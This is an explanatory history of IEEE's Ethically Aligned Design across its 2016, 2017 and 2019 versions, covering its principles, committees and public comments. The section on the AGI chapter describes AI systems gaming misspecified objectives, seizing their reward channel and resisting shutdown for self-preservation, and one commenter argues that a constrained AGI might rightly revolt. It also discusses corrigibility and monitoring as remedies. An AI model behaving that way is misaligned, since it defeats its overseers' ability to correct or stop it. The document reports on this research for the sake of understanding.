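# IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design: from the 2016 draft to the 2019 First Edition, and what came of it

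## How the Initiative began and what Version 1 said (2016)

*Ethically Aligned Design* is a treatise on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems, meaning machines and software that act or decide with little human direction. Volunteer committees wrote it under the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). IEEE published a draft for public comment in December 2016 (Version 1), a second draft in December 2017 (Version 2) and the First Edition in 2019.

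IEEE is an association of engineers and other technical professionals. It had over 400,000 members in more than 160 countries when the first draft came out, according to IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016). Its standards arm, the IEEE Standards Association, develops technical standards, which are agreed specifications that let products from different makers work together or let testers judge them by the same criteria. The Standards Association had over 1,100 active standards at the end of 2016, according to IEEE's press release for the draft. The best known is probably 802.11, the basis of Wi-Fi.

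The treatise's committees worked within Industry Connections, a programme in which people and organisations think through a new technology together before anyone drafts a standard for it. The treatise therefore did not go through the standards process. A group in the programme may publish papers and propose standards projects, but only the Standards Association can approve a project, and a separate working group then drafts the standard. This gave the committees a good deal of freedom over what to write, but they could not make it binding on anyone.

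### The launch

Informal work began in late 2015, according to *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (Newman, 2017), a set of slides by a senior director of the IEEE Standards Association. In April 2016 the association announced the project as the Global Initiative for Ethical Considerations in the Design of Autonomous Systems. By December the name also included artificial intelligence. IEEE's accounts credit the association with the launch and do not single out an individual founder.

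Konstantinos Karachalios, the association's managing director, gave two reasons for the work in *Ethically Aligned Standards* (2017), an issue of IEEE Standards University's magazine on standards education. The first was to get past both fear and uncritical admiration of the technology. A background sheet that IEEE issued with Version 2 changed "fear" to "paranoia". The second was to show that attention to ethical values would help innovation and calm the fear. This was a business argument as well as a moral one, and the Initiative made it openly. John C. Havens, its executive director, wrote in the same issue that members liked to say "ethics is the new green".

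Havens came from outside engineering. He had been a public relations executive and a professional actor, and had written books on technology and wellbeing. Raja Chatila, who chaired the executive committee, was a roboticist at the French national research centre CNRS and a past president of IEEE's Robotics and Automation Society. The vice-chair, Kay Firth-Butterfield, was a British barrister and part-time judge who taught law in Texas.

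Two days after the draft was published, Alan Winfield, a Bristol roboticist who co-chaired one of the committees with Firth-Butterfield, wrote a blog post about the work, also titled *Ethically Aligned Design*. Winfield (2016) recalled a demanding timetable of mostly telephone meetings, with one gathering in The Hague at the end of August, and doubted that the text would have appeared without Havens's energy. He wrote that about 40 percent of the members were women and was pleased that postdocs and doctoral students were among them. In the draft, the Initiative acknowledged that most members came from North America and Europe, and asked others to join.

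### A draft with disclaimers

Version 1 appeared on 13 December 2016. It was 136 pages long, and about a fifth of those pages were lists and biographies of members. Over 100 people contributed, and eight committees each supplied a chapter.

| Chapter | Pages | Issues | One of the issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Principles | 7 | 4 | How to make systems accountable |
| Embedding values | 14 | 7 | Norms that conflict with each other |
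| Methods for ethical research and design | 13 | 12 | Degree programmes without ethics |
| Artificial general intelligence and superintelligence | 7 | 4 | The difficulty of adding safety late |
| Personal data | 12 | 8 | What consent should mean |
| Autonomous weapons | 12 | 11 | Use that nobody can trace to an owner |
| Economics and humanitarian issues | 9 | 9 | Retraining that lags behind the technology |
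| Law | 6 | 4 | Liability for harm |

An "issue" is a problem stated in one sentence, sometimes as a question. Under it the committee gave background, then one or more candidate recommendations, and often a reading list. "Candidate" meant that the members had proposed a recommendation but not yet adopted it as final. IEEE invited written comments until 6 March 2017 and received more than two hundred pages.

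Some of the recommendations are much more usable than others. The committee on embedding values argued that nobody knows how to build a "value" into software, but that programmers can work with norms, which are instructions to act in a certain way in a certain context. A community's norms taken together, it reasoned, should reflect its values. The committee on methods told software engineers to use black-box components, whose workings they cannot inspect, only with extraordinary caution. The economics committee wanted an international clearinghouse to correct media reports about robots and jobs, but did not propose who should run it.

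In the front matter of Version 1, IEEE stated that the document was not an IEEE standard, a code of conduct, a professional code of ethics, a position, a policy statement or a formal report. It attributed the views to the individuals who wrote each section, and said that being listed as a committee member did not imply agreement with the committee's chapter. The liability notice offered the work "as is" and "with all faults". The copyright page had the placeholder "Published Month 20xx".

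The sentence about codes of conduct retreats from the IEEE Standards Association's promise at the launch that committees would propose language for such codes. An early speaker's biography, EU Agenda's *John C. Havens*, credited the Initiative with creating a "Charter Code of Conduct". A likely reason for the retreat is that IEEE already had a code of ethics for its members, which a volunteer programme was in no position to rewrite. Greg Adamson, a member of the Initiative's executive committee, reported in the IEEE Standards University issue that a White House and New York University workshop had called on IEEE by name to update that code for AI, and that IEEE was still considering its answer.

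The Initiative also sought to influence practice through standards. By December 2016 the Standards Association had approved three projects that the Initiative had inspired: P7000, a process for dealing with ethical concerns during system design; P7001, on the transparency of autonomous systems; and P7002, on data privacy. All three were still being drafted.

### The General Principles

Firth-Butterfield and Winfield's committee set out four principles for every kind of system, from driverless cars to chatbots: human benefit, responsibility, transparency, and education and awareness.

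Under the principle of human benefit, which the executive summary calls the principle of human rights, the committee asked how to ensure that AI and autonomous systems do not infringe human rights. It cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, several United Nations conventions and the Geneva Conventions as background, and drew three demands from them. Designers and operators should respect rights, freedoms, dignity and cultural diversity. A system must be verifiably safe and secure for as long as it operates. If it causes harm, it must always be possible to discover the root cause, a property the committee called traceability.

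The committee made two candidate recommendations. The first was for governance frameworks, including standards and regulators, to oversee the assurance of systems and the investigation of accidents, partly to give the public grounds for trust. The second was for a method of turning legal obligations into policy and technical requirements. The committee's demand about machines thus led it to call for institutions, much like those in aviation, where investigators expect to find usable records after a crash. The committee did not specify who should investigate or how serious a harm must be to trigger an inquiry.

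Some of the missing detail appears under transparency, which the committee defined as being able to discover how and why a system made a particular decision. Different people need different kinds of transparency. The owner of a care robot might press a "why-did-you-do-that button" and hear an explanation. An accident investigator needs sensor readings and internal states to be stored securely, as in a flight recorder. A certifying agency needs to see the algorithms and how their makers verified them. The committee asked for standards with measurable, testable levels of transparency, a request that the P7001 project took up. This is one of the chapter's two most concrete proposals. The other, under responsibility, is a register where producers or users of autonomous systems would record each system's intended use, training data, sensors, algorithms and optimisation goal. Under the fourth principle,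 which is less detailed, the committee called for public education about misuse and imagined police officers giving workshops on safe AI as they now give safety talks in schools.

### Artificial general intelligence and superintelligence

The fourth chapter concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the committee took to mean a system that performs at or above human level across several fields, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far exceed human performance. In 2016, only a small number of nonprofits, university groups and company laboratories did technical research on how to keep such systems in line with human intentions, now usually called alignment research. The chapter included that research in a document published by a very large engineering association. The First Edition left the chapter out.

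Members of this circle wrote the chapter. Malo Bourgon, chief operating officer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Richard Mallah, director of AI projects at the Future of Life Institute, chaired a committee of six. The others were Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, Bart Selman of Cornell, Carrick Flynn of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville. The endnotes cite Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, work by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Omohundro, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by Dario Amodei and colleagues, and papers by Nate Soares, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Armstrong and others, including Christiano and Yampolskiy themselves. The chapter gave one school's account of the problem, and its references included few dissenting views.

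The committee started with the problem of misspecified objectives. Developers build an AI system to score well on an objective function, a formula that stands in for what they want. If the formula leaves something out, a weak system can do only limited damage, but a capable one acting on its own in many settings may find a way to score highly that nobody intended. The committee took three examples from Amodei and colleagues: a system may fail when conditions differ from those of its training, try dangerous actions in order to learn, or try to seize control of the channel that delivers its reward. It also took a more general argument from Bostrom and Omohundro. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interruption, so a sufficiently capable system is likely to pursue resources and its own preservation unless its objective explicitly discourages this.

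The committee's response was a research programme for developers:

- work on the known problems of AI safety
- tools that let operators understand a system's reasoning
- secure environments for testing systems that may be unsafe
- systems that fail gracefully when inputs or circumstances change
- systems that are "corrigible"

The term "corrigible" comes from Soares and colleagues. A corrigible system helps its operators shut it down or modify it, or at least does not resist. This is harder to achieve than fitting an off switch. If a system earns its score by finishing a task, it loses that score when switched off, so by the argument about self-preservation it has a reason to resist.

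A second issue is that safety may be hard to add afterwards. The committee's example was the C programming language, which marks the end of a piece of text with a null character instead of storing the text's length at the front. This saved memory and looked elegant. But a program can start copying such text without having its length, and unless it checks that the text fits, the text can run past the space reserved for it and overwrite whatever lies next in memory. Attackers have exploited these "buffer overflows" ever since. The committee argued that the designers of C could perhaps have avoided the flaw if they had been thinking about security.

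The analogy shows well how an early convenience can become very hard to undo, but it is less help to a team that must choose now. The committee advised developers to pick a method that will lead to a system they can easily align, but it did not name one. It described only a spectrum. At the difficult end is brute-force search, which is how evolution produced brains, and nobody could easily rework a brain to be trustworthy with unchecked power. At the other end are perfectly understandable systems. The committee expected real systems to fall in between.

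The committee's test for "safe by design" is more usable. If everything goes according to plan, the safety precautions should turn out to be unnecessary. A system with strong incentives to manipulate its operators is not safe by design if only their restrictions on its actions prevent it from doing so. Developers should still use confinement, tripwires and monitors, but as a fallback in case the design fails.

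The rest of the chapter recommends that organisations trying to build very capable systems set up review boards of impartial experts, like those in medicine, and involve them from the beginning of a project. The committee cited Google DeepMind and Lucid AI as already having such boards. It recommended a special review if a system far outperforms expectations, improves itself rapidly or resists correction. It also wanted systems designed so that good outcomes depend as little as possible on the virtue of the people in charge. This is in tension with corrigibility, since a machine that accepts every correction is only as good as whoever is correcting it, but the chapter doesn't address the problem.

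The committee said researchers should share safety work freely across companies and borders, and should be able to tell the wider field, without fear of retaliation, when their own laboratory falls short of best practice. It thought the case for openness was "not quite so clear-cut" for other research on capable systems, because disclosure carries its own risks. The chapter closes with Bostrom's principle that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity.

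Some of the Initiative's leaders had other priorities. Three months later, Adamson wrote in the IEEE Standards University issue that the devices of the time were far from sentient and that the challenge lay in their social effects.

### Autonomous weapons

Mallah also chaired the weapons committee. Its nine members included Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the roboticist Noel Sharkey, and Ryan Gariepy, whose company Clearpath Robotics had publicly opposed "killer robots" in 2014.

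The committee wanted clear definitions because people often cited the lack of them as a reason not to move toward international controls. It proposed a modest definition of autonomy as the delegation of decisions to a machine. A chess program is autonomous in this sense because its programmer did not choose every move in advance. A weapon can be autonomous in some functions but not others. For example, it might search for targets by itself while a person chooses which to attack.

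The committee's central demand was meaningful human control over individual attacks, with a commander who is present, aware of the situation as it unfolds, and able to decide. It called for a ban on weapons that operate without such control. It also recognized that human approval can be a formality. If an operator approves a shot and the weapon fires several minutes later, the approval may no longer fit what is happening. Operators of defensive systems such as Phalanx and Iron Dome, which intercept incoming missiles and shells within seconds, have little to decide except when to switch them off.

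To make human control provable, the committee asked for audit trails of who authorised what, kept on tamper-proof equipment with an open design that outsiders could check. It also asked for markings on the weapon and in its software to identify whoever deployed it. It wanted the hardware that enforces human approval to be inseparable from the hardware that runs the weapon, so that nobody could later remove the approval step and keep a working weapon. Because opposing machines might react faster than people could follow, it suggested limited ammunition and "circuit breakers" to slow escalation.

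These proposals are not fully consistent. The committee declared it unethical to design autonomous weapons for use against people, but also explained how to mark them, secure them and vet the customers who buy them. A reader could take the chapter as a case for a ban or as a guide to responsible manufacture, and the members themselves may well not have decided which it was.

The committee argued that professional codes of conduct have a loophole because they govern how engineers behave but seldom cover what they build. It wanted professional bodies to extend their codes to members' decisions to work on technology that threatens humanity, and to give members somewhere to ask whether a project would break humanitarian or human rights law. It also said engineers should find out who funds their work, what it is for and how others could foreseeably misuse it. The committee allowed that if the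 result only assists human decisions, as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, this "may act as a justification" for the research.

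## Public comment and Version 2 (2017)

IEEE planned to publish the comments on Version 1 by 10 April 2017, discuss them at a meeting in Austin in June and release a second draft in the autumn. Version 2 came out on 12 December, according to Calvo and Peters in *Engineers, philosophers and sociologists release ethical design guidelines for future technology*. By then the Initiative had grown from about 100 members to more than 250. The draft had thirteen chapters, up from eight, and by IEEE's count over 120 issues and candidate recommendations, up from over 80.

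IEEE put the two hundred-odd pages of responses online. *EADv2 Feedback*, IEEE's matching file for the next round, says the editors posted every contribution unedited except for fonts and spacing. Sara Mattingly-Jordan, a Virginia Tech academic, wrote a report on insights from the first round, *Becoming a Leader in Global Ethics*. By 20 November, IEEE was offering the report to readers in an announcement that Intellectual Property Watch reprinted in *New Standards Projects At IEEE On Ethics Of Autonomous And Intelligent Systems* (2017).

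### What the commenters wanted

Respondents included campaigners and companies. Privacy International, a London group that works on surveillance and data, sent a *Submission to the IEEE Global Initiative for Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence*. Artificial General Intelligence Inc., a small company, posted its response on a blogging site in January 2017.

The company objected to the whole approach. It argued that nobody had shown AGI to be close, and that by treating it as a present danger IEEE would spread fear and slow research. It also complained that IEEE did not separate research from products. In its view, driverless cars need ethical scrutiny because they can kill people, but academic work on AGI does not. Although the company dismissed the danger of AGI as remote, it also warned that if AGI did arrive, rules binding it to human purposes would make it a slave, and a mind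 cleverer than its owners might revolt with some justification. It therefore argued that a sentient machine should have the rights of a person.

A much more detailed set of comments came from Japan. Arisa Ema and Katsue Nagakura ran workshops for 44 people in Nagoya, Kyoto and Tokyo in April and May 2017, after the deadline for written comments, and planned to take the results to the Austin meeting. They transcribed the discussions, let participants correct the text, and listed the remarks individually without combining them into a common view. The list, the IEEE Global AI Ethics Japan Committee's *IEEE Workshop in Japan 参加者からのコメント* (2017), gives each speaker's sector but no names. Twenty-three participants were academics, and the rest came from government, industry, the media and elsewhere.

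Many participants doubted that engineers would use the text. One from government said companies were keeping their distance because accepting so much accountability would be putting a noose around their own necks. Others wanted lists of permitted and forbidden practices, or worked cases, arguing that developers who see only grey areas become timid. Several asked whether the recommendations were for the person who writes an algorithm, the person who trains it on data, the company or the state. But some participants saw a commercial use for strict standards. One from industry said that a company gets ahead of its competitors when only its technology can meet a demanding standard.

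A computer scientist asked how IEEE could write a standard, which narrows variety, and also respect cultural diversity. The list has no reply. A journalist or other media participant had asked whether countries with little awareness of human rights could take part. An academic answered that IEEE had to treat the United Nations' declaration of human rights as a shared minimum, however much other values differ.

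One government participant asked IEEE to explain how it had used each comment, or at least to say which ones it had adopted and which it had not. IEEE did not do this for the written round. The Initiative admitted in the *Executive Summary* of Version 2 that it had meant to "directly accept or review all feedback" but had been "(happily) overwhelmed". Instead, it offered a wider membership and a glossary as general remedies.

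### The "Western" draft

Many commenters found Version 1 too "Western". IEEE accepted the criticism and attributed the problem to its early membership, which was largely North American and European. It added members from China, Korea, Japan, Brazil, Mexico, Russia, Iran, Thailand and Israel, and supported members who translated the first draft's summary. It also asked newer members to report on the ethics of these technologies in their own regions. An outreach committee began looking for relevant work by women, people of colour and students. IEEE's 2017 slides also mention workshops in Mumbai, Japan and China.

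The leadership changed much less. Raja Chatila, Kay Firth-Butterfield and John Havens kept the three top posts. Between them they also co-chaired six of the thirteen committees that wrote chapters, including two of the five that wrote new ones, on policy (Firth-Butterfield) and well-being (Havens). New members could comment and contribute, but the people who had shaped Version 1 still held many of the influential positions on Version 2.

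The Initiative responded in the text mainly by adding a chapter on classical ethics. The chapter's committee, led by Jared Bielby, drew on more than two thousand years of religious and secular moral thought, including traditions from outside Europe. It also asked whether a system with no morality of its own can make decisions that have moral consequences. Yet the background to the first issue in IEEE's *Classical Ethics in A/IS* starts with Plato and Aristotle, who divided life into the individual, the family and the city. In the executive summary, IEEE also based its idea of the good life on Aristotle and mentioned Shinto, Confucian and African Ubuntu ethics in only one sentence.

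Listing more traditions does not settle what to do when they conflict. IEEE's teaching on engineering ethics reaches Japanese textbooks, for example, but one participant in the Japan Committee said its American-style encouragement of whistle-blowing would be impossible in Japan. In Version 1, the AGI committee had recommended that researchers be free to report their own laboratory's failings without retaliation. The Initiative would have to overrule the participant's objection to keep that recommendation, whoever the Initiative's members were.

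### The glossary and "A/IS"

Commenters also complained that different committees used key terms in different ways. *A Glossary for Discussion of Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Jordan, Day and Ingram, 2017) was meant to address this. (Jordan is the Mattingly-Jordan who wrote the report on the comments.) Jordan, Day and Ingram asked committee chairs for terms, searched journals from 1970 onward for definitions, and chose those that were broadest or most cited by other scholars. The glossary has five columns for each term, covering ordinary language, computing, engineering, government and social science, and philosophy.

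The glossary is useful for finding out why two people are misunderstanding each other. Under "accountability", a computer scientist finds rules for looking after data in the cloud, an engineer finds a professional duty to behave honourably, and a philosopher finds a distinction between answering for one's reasons and being open to sanction. But Jordan and her colleagues did not choose among these meanings, and they wrote that none of the definitions was final or mandatory. Many cells contain only an invitation to send suggestions. Some entries seem to come from a keyword search. The policy definition of "artificial", for example, comes from American food regulations and concerns flavourings. The committees still had no common vocabulary when Version 2 came out, but IEEE hoped to have one by mid-2018.

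The Initiative did settle one term, replacing Version 1's "AI/AS" (artificial intelligence and autonomous systems) with "A/IS" (autonomous and intelligent systems) in Version 2. IEEE argued that people can discuss technology that extends human intelligence or runs robots without using the words "artificial intelligence", and that the new phrase covers more fields, including machine learning and robotics.

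The change removes a disputed word but doesn't make the subject any clearer. A participant in Japan had wanted IEEE to separate the problems peculiar to AI from those of any complicated machine, and a broader label makes this harder. The glossary committee still needed the old word. It explained the closely related "AIS" using "Artificial Intelligence", and left all four specialist columns blank.

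### New chapters

The roboticist Ronald Arkin and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson chaired the committee on affective computing, which concerns machines that detect, imitate or influence emotion. The committee's main demand was that such machines should not do harm by amplifying or damping what people feel. It added that even crude synthetic emotions already affect how the public and policy makers see a system. A companion robot that looks sad when its owner leaves the room would be a simple example. One of the new standards projects, P7008, dealt with "nudges", which are open or hidden suggestions by a machine meant to influence behaviour or emotion.

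Some participants in the Japanese workshops felt that the 2016 draft lacked a discussion of how people and computers interact. They mentioned that they already expected the next draft to cover affective computing. The Initiative had therefore probably chosen at least this topic before it worked through the comments, rather than in response to them.

The mixed reality committee dealt with technology that blends digital images and sounds with a person's physical surroundings, and was concerned with who controls that blend. If software can personalise what each person sees in real time, two people in the same room may see different surroundings, and the software's owner may know a great deal about both of them. The committee expected the technology to become harder to notice as headsets give way to smaller, subtler devices.

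IEEE addressed governments more directly in Version 2's policy chapter than it had in Version 1. It wanted policies that support international legal norms, train a workforce, regulate for public safety and educate the public about AI's social effects. It also told governments to "attain research and development leadership", which is ordinary advice for one country but awkward in a text addressed to all of them, because they can't all lead. Version 1's committee on AGI had wanted laboratories to share safety work across borders, but they have a reason to withhold it if their countries are competing for leadership.

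### Well-being as a principle

Laura Musikanski and Havens chaired the fifth new chapter, on well-being. Version 2 also added well-being to the General Principles, raising their number from four to five. The new principle asks designers and users of A/IS to "prioritize metrics of well-being". Among the original four, "human benefit" became human rights, "responsibility" became accountability, "education and awareness" narrowed to awareness of misuse, and transparency stayed.

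IEEE argued that anyone who claims a technology benefits humanity needs some way to measure the benefit. The usual indicators are profit, occupational safety and fiscal health. IEEE argued that these miss psychological, social and environmental effects, though it did not reject them. For example, a product might sell well and injure nobody, yet leave its users lonelier. Well-being metrics could help companies detect such harm and find worthwhile products they would otherwise overlook. IEEE applied the same reasoning to countries and wrote that a broader kind of prosperity should matter more than growth in productivity or gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces.

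This is a sound and fairly familiar criticism of GDP, but it is less clear why a company would act on it. A media participant in Japan had asked whether another measure would have any value in a business model, and thought the assumption that economies must grow needed a separate debate. The Initiative usually answered that ethics helps innovation. That answer works when well-being and profit align, but not when they conflict, which is when the principle matters most.

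The principle also faces the problem of misspecified objectives, which the Initiative's own AGI committee had described. A well-being index can leave out something people want. Havens chaired the standards project P7010, which was meant to identify well-being data that systems would analyse and use in their programming to actively increase human well-being. A regulator who checks an index once a year can notice when it misleads, but a system that continually adjusts its behaviour to raise the index may first find ways to do so without improving well-being. This is a reason to keep the measure separate from the objective, though not to go back to profit, which has the same defect in a worse form.

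### What happened to the old chapters

The law chapter changed most visibly. Version 1 did not discuss whether a machine could have a legal status of its own, as Dent-Spargo (2018) noted in *Ethical Robot Design v.2*, an article for robotics lawyers. Version 2 opens the chapter with that question, partly because of the comments. The European Parliament had also raised it in February 2017, suggesting that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons", responsible for damage they cause. The Initiative did not recommend personhood. It wanted the law to treat A/IS as property, and it wanted governments and industry to decide which decisions people must never delegate to machines and who is responsible for harm. Artificial General Intelligence Inc. had asked for the opposite. The Initiative's approach is also more practical, because a machine with no money cannot compensate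 anyone, and its makers might welcome personhood as a way to shift liability from themselves to the machine.

The Initiative also said that where a public authority uses such a system, the parties to a case, their lawyers and the court should have reasonable access to the data the system used and produced. The system should leave an audit trail that outsiders can verify, and its overseers should be able to see its logic "if possible". That qualifier allows for a difficulty several people in Japan had raised, that nobody can read the reasons for a decision from a neural network's weights. One participant had instead wanted accident inquiries that look for causes separately from any attempt to assign blame, as in aviation. Giving litigants access to data helps more with assigning blame than with finding causes.

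The committee on embedding values kept its approach of working with the norms of a particular community, but added that developers should first identify the norms relevant to the system's task. Some of the Japanese participants warned that if a community discriminates against women, a system that learns its norms will help preserve the discrimination. They wanted a built-in way for people to object and revise the system. Developers can reject a bad norm on the basis of IEEE's insistence on human rights, but they still need a procedure for identifying one.

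The executive summary describes the AGI chapter in a new, sceptical tone. IEEE wrote of "alleged" AGI and ASI, and attributed to "some theories" the view that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous and harder to correct as systems approach and surpass AGI. But the committee had made the same argument in Version 1. The summary's next claim is, if anything, bolder: it is likely that not all AGI-level designs can be aligned with human interests, so developers should find out how each will behave as it becomes more capable.

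Malo Bourgon and Richard Mallah still chaired the AGI committee, and its name appears without "alleged" in the list of committees a few pages later. The summary of the classical ethics chapter also uses "alleged", to describe the autonomy of machines. The scepticism therefore probably came from whoever edited the chapter summaries rather than from a change of mind among the AGI committee. The committee's chapter stayed ahead of the one on personal data and grew from seven pages to ten (pages 73 to 82).

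The editors may have been responding to people who thought AGI was out of place. Several participants in Japan felt the chapter made the whole document seem to be about the distant future, and one wanted it moved to the end. In the summary, IEEE did group AGI with weapons, affective computing and mixed reality under "Future Technology Concerns". But workshop participants were divided. One from industry liked having a separate chapter because it could distinguish AGI from the machine learning that companies wanted to use immediately. A computer scientist thought the committee had been too cautious and should have said more about AGI itself.

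"Future" is an odd heading for weapons, given that the weapons committee had discussed missile defences already in service. Peter Asaro, a philosopher and prominent campaigner against autonomous weapons, was the new chair for the weapons chapter (pages 113 to 130). The chapter's main demands were close to those of Version 1: meaningful human control, audit trails, predictable behaviour, trained and identifiable operators, and professional codes that cover work on weapons. IEEE also wanted learning systems to explain their decisions to their operators.

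It kept "Reframing" in the title. Some of the Japanese participants had objected to the word because it suggested that IEEE accepted such weapons and only wanted to describe them differently. They asked why it did not either say "ban" or state the principle that would make some uses acceptable. The summary contains neither the word nor such a principle. Most of its points are requirements for building and operating a weapon, so a reader who stopped there would probably miss the call for a ban in Version 1.

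One complaint about the economics chapter was that it had little on employment. In its summary, IEEE wrote about internet access, humanitarian aid and people-centred institutions, but did not mention jobs.

### The plan for the final text

IEEE invited comments again and promised a final version in 2019. A new organising committee, with members from every committee and every standards working group, would draw up criteria for a vote on each candidate recommendation. Candidates that passed would become full recommendations. The criteria would be based on the General Principles, and the voting on the Standards Association's rules for reaching consensus. The organisers also promised to find a rigorous method for dealing with the comments from both rounds, and to use the glossary to make the committees' terminology consistent.

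The result would be a handbook for technologists and policy makers, "very likely" arranged by theme or principle and no longer by committee. IEEE also hoped to turn it into teaching material for universities. Calvo and Peters wrote that professional organisations would implement the guidelines once they were adopted, but IEEE itself said that the recommendations would not be its official position and that organisations could use whichever parts they liked.

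## The First Edition: what was added, reworded and left out (2018 to 2019)

IEEE took comments on Version 2 until 18 March 2018 and received more than 300 pages, 50% more than in the first round. Its list of contributors has just over seventy entries, including Intel, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (an American digital rights group) and a faith and science forum in Ontario. Sixteen of the entries came from groups of engineering students at the University of Virginia. In its account of the process, IEEE did not list which comments it had accepted. The only way to see what became of an objection is to compare Version 2 with the First Edition, and even when a change matches a comment, the comment may not have caused it.

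### Objections to the foundations

Downes (2018), who worked at Canada's National Research Council, questioned in *Review of Ethically Aligned Design* whether engineers should be doing this work at all. He argued that ethics is a specialised discipline that deals with values rather than facts, so there may be no consensus to find. He doubted that a series of engineering "issues" could capture ethics. He also objected that the classical ethics committee had looked for foundations in economics and politics, and asked why it had not chosen physics, biology or astrology.

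His slides date from three weeks before the deadline, but his name is not on IEEE's list. The committees may never have seen the slides, and they changed nothing he had complained about. The First Edition is still a series of issues, and the classical ethics chapter still begins with the Greek scheme of individual, family and city. The remark about astrology is a little unfair, because the committee did justify the scheme by explaining that Western ethics grew out of it and that modern philosophers later separated individual morality from economics and politics. The history is interesting but gives a designer little to work with.

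ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, wanted international human rights law to be the minimum standard for the whole document, "the floor, and not the ceiling". IEEE had not explained how rights related to well-being, and ARTICLE 19 warned that pursuing well-being indicators could work against rights. Its example, governments that put economic growth first, was a poor one because IEEE had proposed well-being as an alternative to growth. A better example would be a surveillance system that raises reported satisfaction by making most people in a city feel safer, but invades everyone's privacy.

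IEEE also changed how the principles relate beneficence to human rights. In Version 2, as Downes's slides quote it, the principles were meant to embody human beneficence "as a superset of Human Rights". The First Edition changed this to "within human rights", which makes rights the limit on the pursuit of benefit. Two people from ARTICLE 19, Vidushi Marda and Niels ten Oever, are among the chapter's contributors. But the committee added no procedure for cases where a well-being measure and a right conflict.

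ARTICLE 19 had objected to a passage in Version 2 about rethinking human rights for the digital world, because the United Nations had confirmed in 2012 that rights apply online as they do offline. But in the First Edition, IEEE wrote that digital human rights "don't exist" until people everywhere have tools and policies that give them control over their identity and data. IEEE probably meant that a right is of little use to someone who cannot exercise it. Taken literally, though, the sentence implies that people without such tools have no digital rights for a company to violate, even though they most need protection.

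Ross Nippoldt, a software tester at Thomson Reuters, made a simpler objection. He listed industries that had failed to regulate themselves, from banking to tobacco, and asked for unbiased checks by third parties. The First Edition comes close to this in an endnote, which says that qualified agencies should certify A/IS before deployment, "with participation or control of public authorities".

### What grew and what shrank

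IEEE released the First Edition in March 2019. The code on its back cover ends in "03-19", and CSER's *IEEE Ethically Aligned Design published* (2019), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, reports the launch on 25 March. Some sources give April, including NSPE's *IEEE Releases Ethics Guide in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems Design* (2019), an article from the American society for professional engineers. The confusion probably started with IEEE, whose slides for a standards meeting on 26 March give 10 April as the launch date. IEEE may have held an event that day for a text that was already online.

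The book has 291 pages. These are the chapters whose length changed most:

| Chapter | Version 1 | Version 2 | First Edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 6 | 16 | 71 |
| Economics, later sustainable development | 9 | 15 | 29 |
| Personal data | 12 | 30 | 14 |
| AGI and superintelligence | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Autonomous weapons | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Mixed reality | none | 23 | 0 |

Law now takes up about a quarter of the book. The law committee had new chairs, John Casey and Nicolas Economou. Economou ran H5, a firm that helps lawyers search large collections of documents. Version 2's law chapter opened with the legal status of machines. The First Edition covers that question second, after a much longer discussion of the use of A/IS in the legal system, such as in decisions by courts and police. The committee asked what would justify trusting A/IS in that work, and based its answer on effectiveness,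 competence, accountability and transparency.

The leadership also became less concentrated. Raja Chatila, Kay Firth-Butterfield and John Havens kept the top three posts, but between them they now co-chaired three of the thirteen chapter committees instead of six, and Firth-Butterfield chaired none.

### Eight principles and three pillars

The General Principles grew from five to eight, and IEEE reworded all of the existing ones.

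| Principle | Version 2 | First Edition |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Do not infringe them | Respect, promote and protect them |
| Well-being | Prioritise metrics of well-being | Make increased well-being a primary criterion of success |
| Accountability | Designers and operators are responsible and accountable | Systems provide an unambiguous rationale for all decisions |
| Transparency | Systems operate transparently | The basis of a decision is always discoverable |
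| Awareness of misuse | Minimise the risks of misuse | Guard against all potential misuses and risks |
| Data agency | none | People can access and securely share their data, and control their identity |
| Effectiveness | none | Creators and operators give evidence that a system works and suits its purpose |
| Competence | none | Creators specify the skill that safe operation needs, and operators have it |

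Most of the new wording is stricter. IEEE used "shall" in seven of the eight principles. In standards, that word marks a requirement, but the First Edition is not a standard and nobody can test a product against it. Some demands are now too strict to meet. For example, a developer can reduce the misuse of a general-purpose tool but cannot guard against all of it.

Effectiveness is the most practical addition. Under this principle, creators should define measures of how well a system meets its objectives, make the results available to users, certifiers and regulators, and explain how to interpret them. If the measurements come from samples, they should include the margin of error. A carmaker, for example, should be able to produce figures for a single driverless car and for the whole fleet. Bruce Hedin, H5's principal scientist, and Economou both contributed to the General Principles chapter,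 so the effectiveness and competence principles may well have come from the law committee's work.

Competence concerns the operator. As automated decisions become routine, people grow less likely, and perhaps less able, to question them. The committee wanted operators to know when to overrule a system, and it wanted creators to build in safeguards such as warnings or fewer functions for novice operators.

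The First Edition made data agency a principle, though it cut more than half the pages from the chapter on the subject. The principle responds to the failure of consent, as people click through long terms because they want the service. The committee proposed software that each person would own and control, and that would decide for each request who may process which data and for what purpose.

IEEE placed three "pillars", or broad aims, above the principles. The first, universal human values, means that A/IS should respect rights, increase well-being and serve everyone, not one nation or company. The second, political self-determination and data agency, rests on the claim that these systems can support democracy only if people control the data that represents them. The third, technical dependability, means that systems should reliably do what their designers intended and that others should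 be able to check that they do. A grid linking the principles to the pillars assigns transparency, accountability and data agency to all three but awareness of misuse to only one, which is odd for a principle that covers both hacking and the abuse of personal data.

The pillars mainly sort the contents, though the first fits a useful correction in the First Edition's summary. In Version 2's summary, IEEE had told every government to seek leadership in research and development. In the First Edition, IEEE instead asked them to make governance and ethics core parts of research, development, acquisition and use.

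### Accountability

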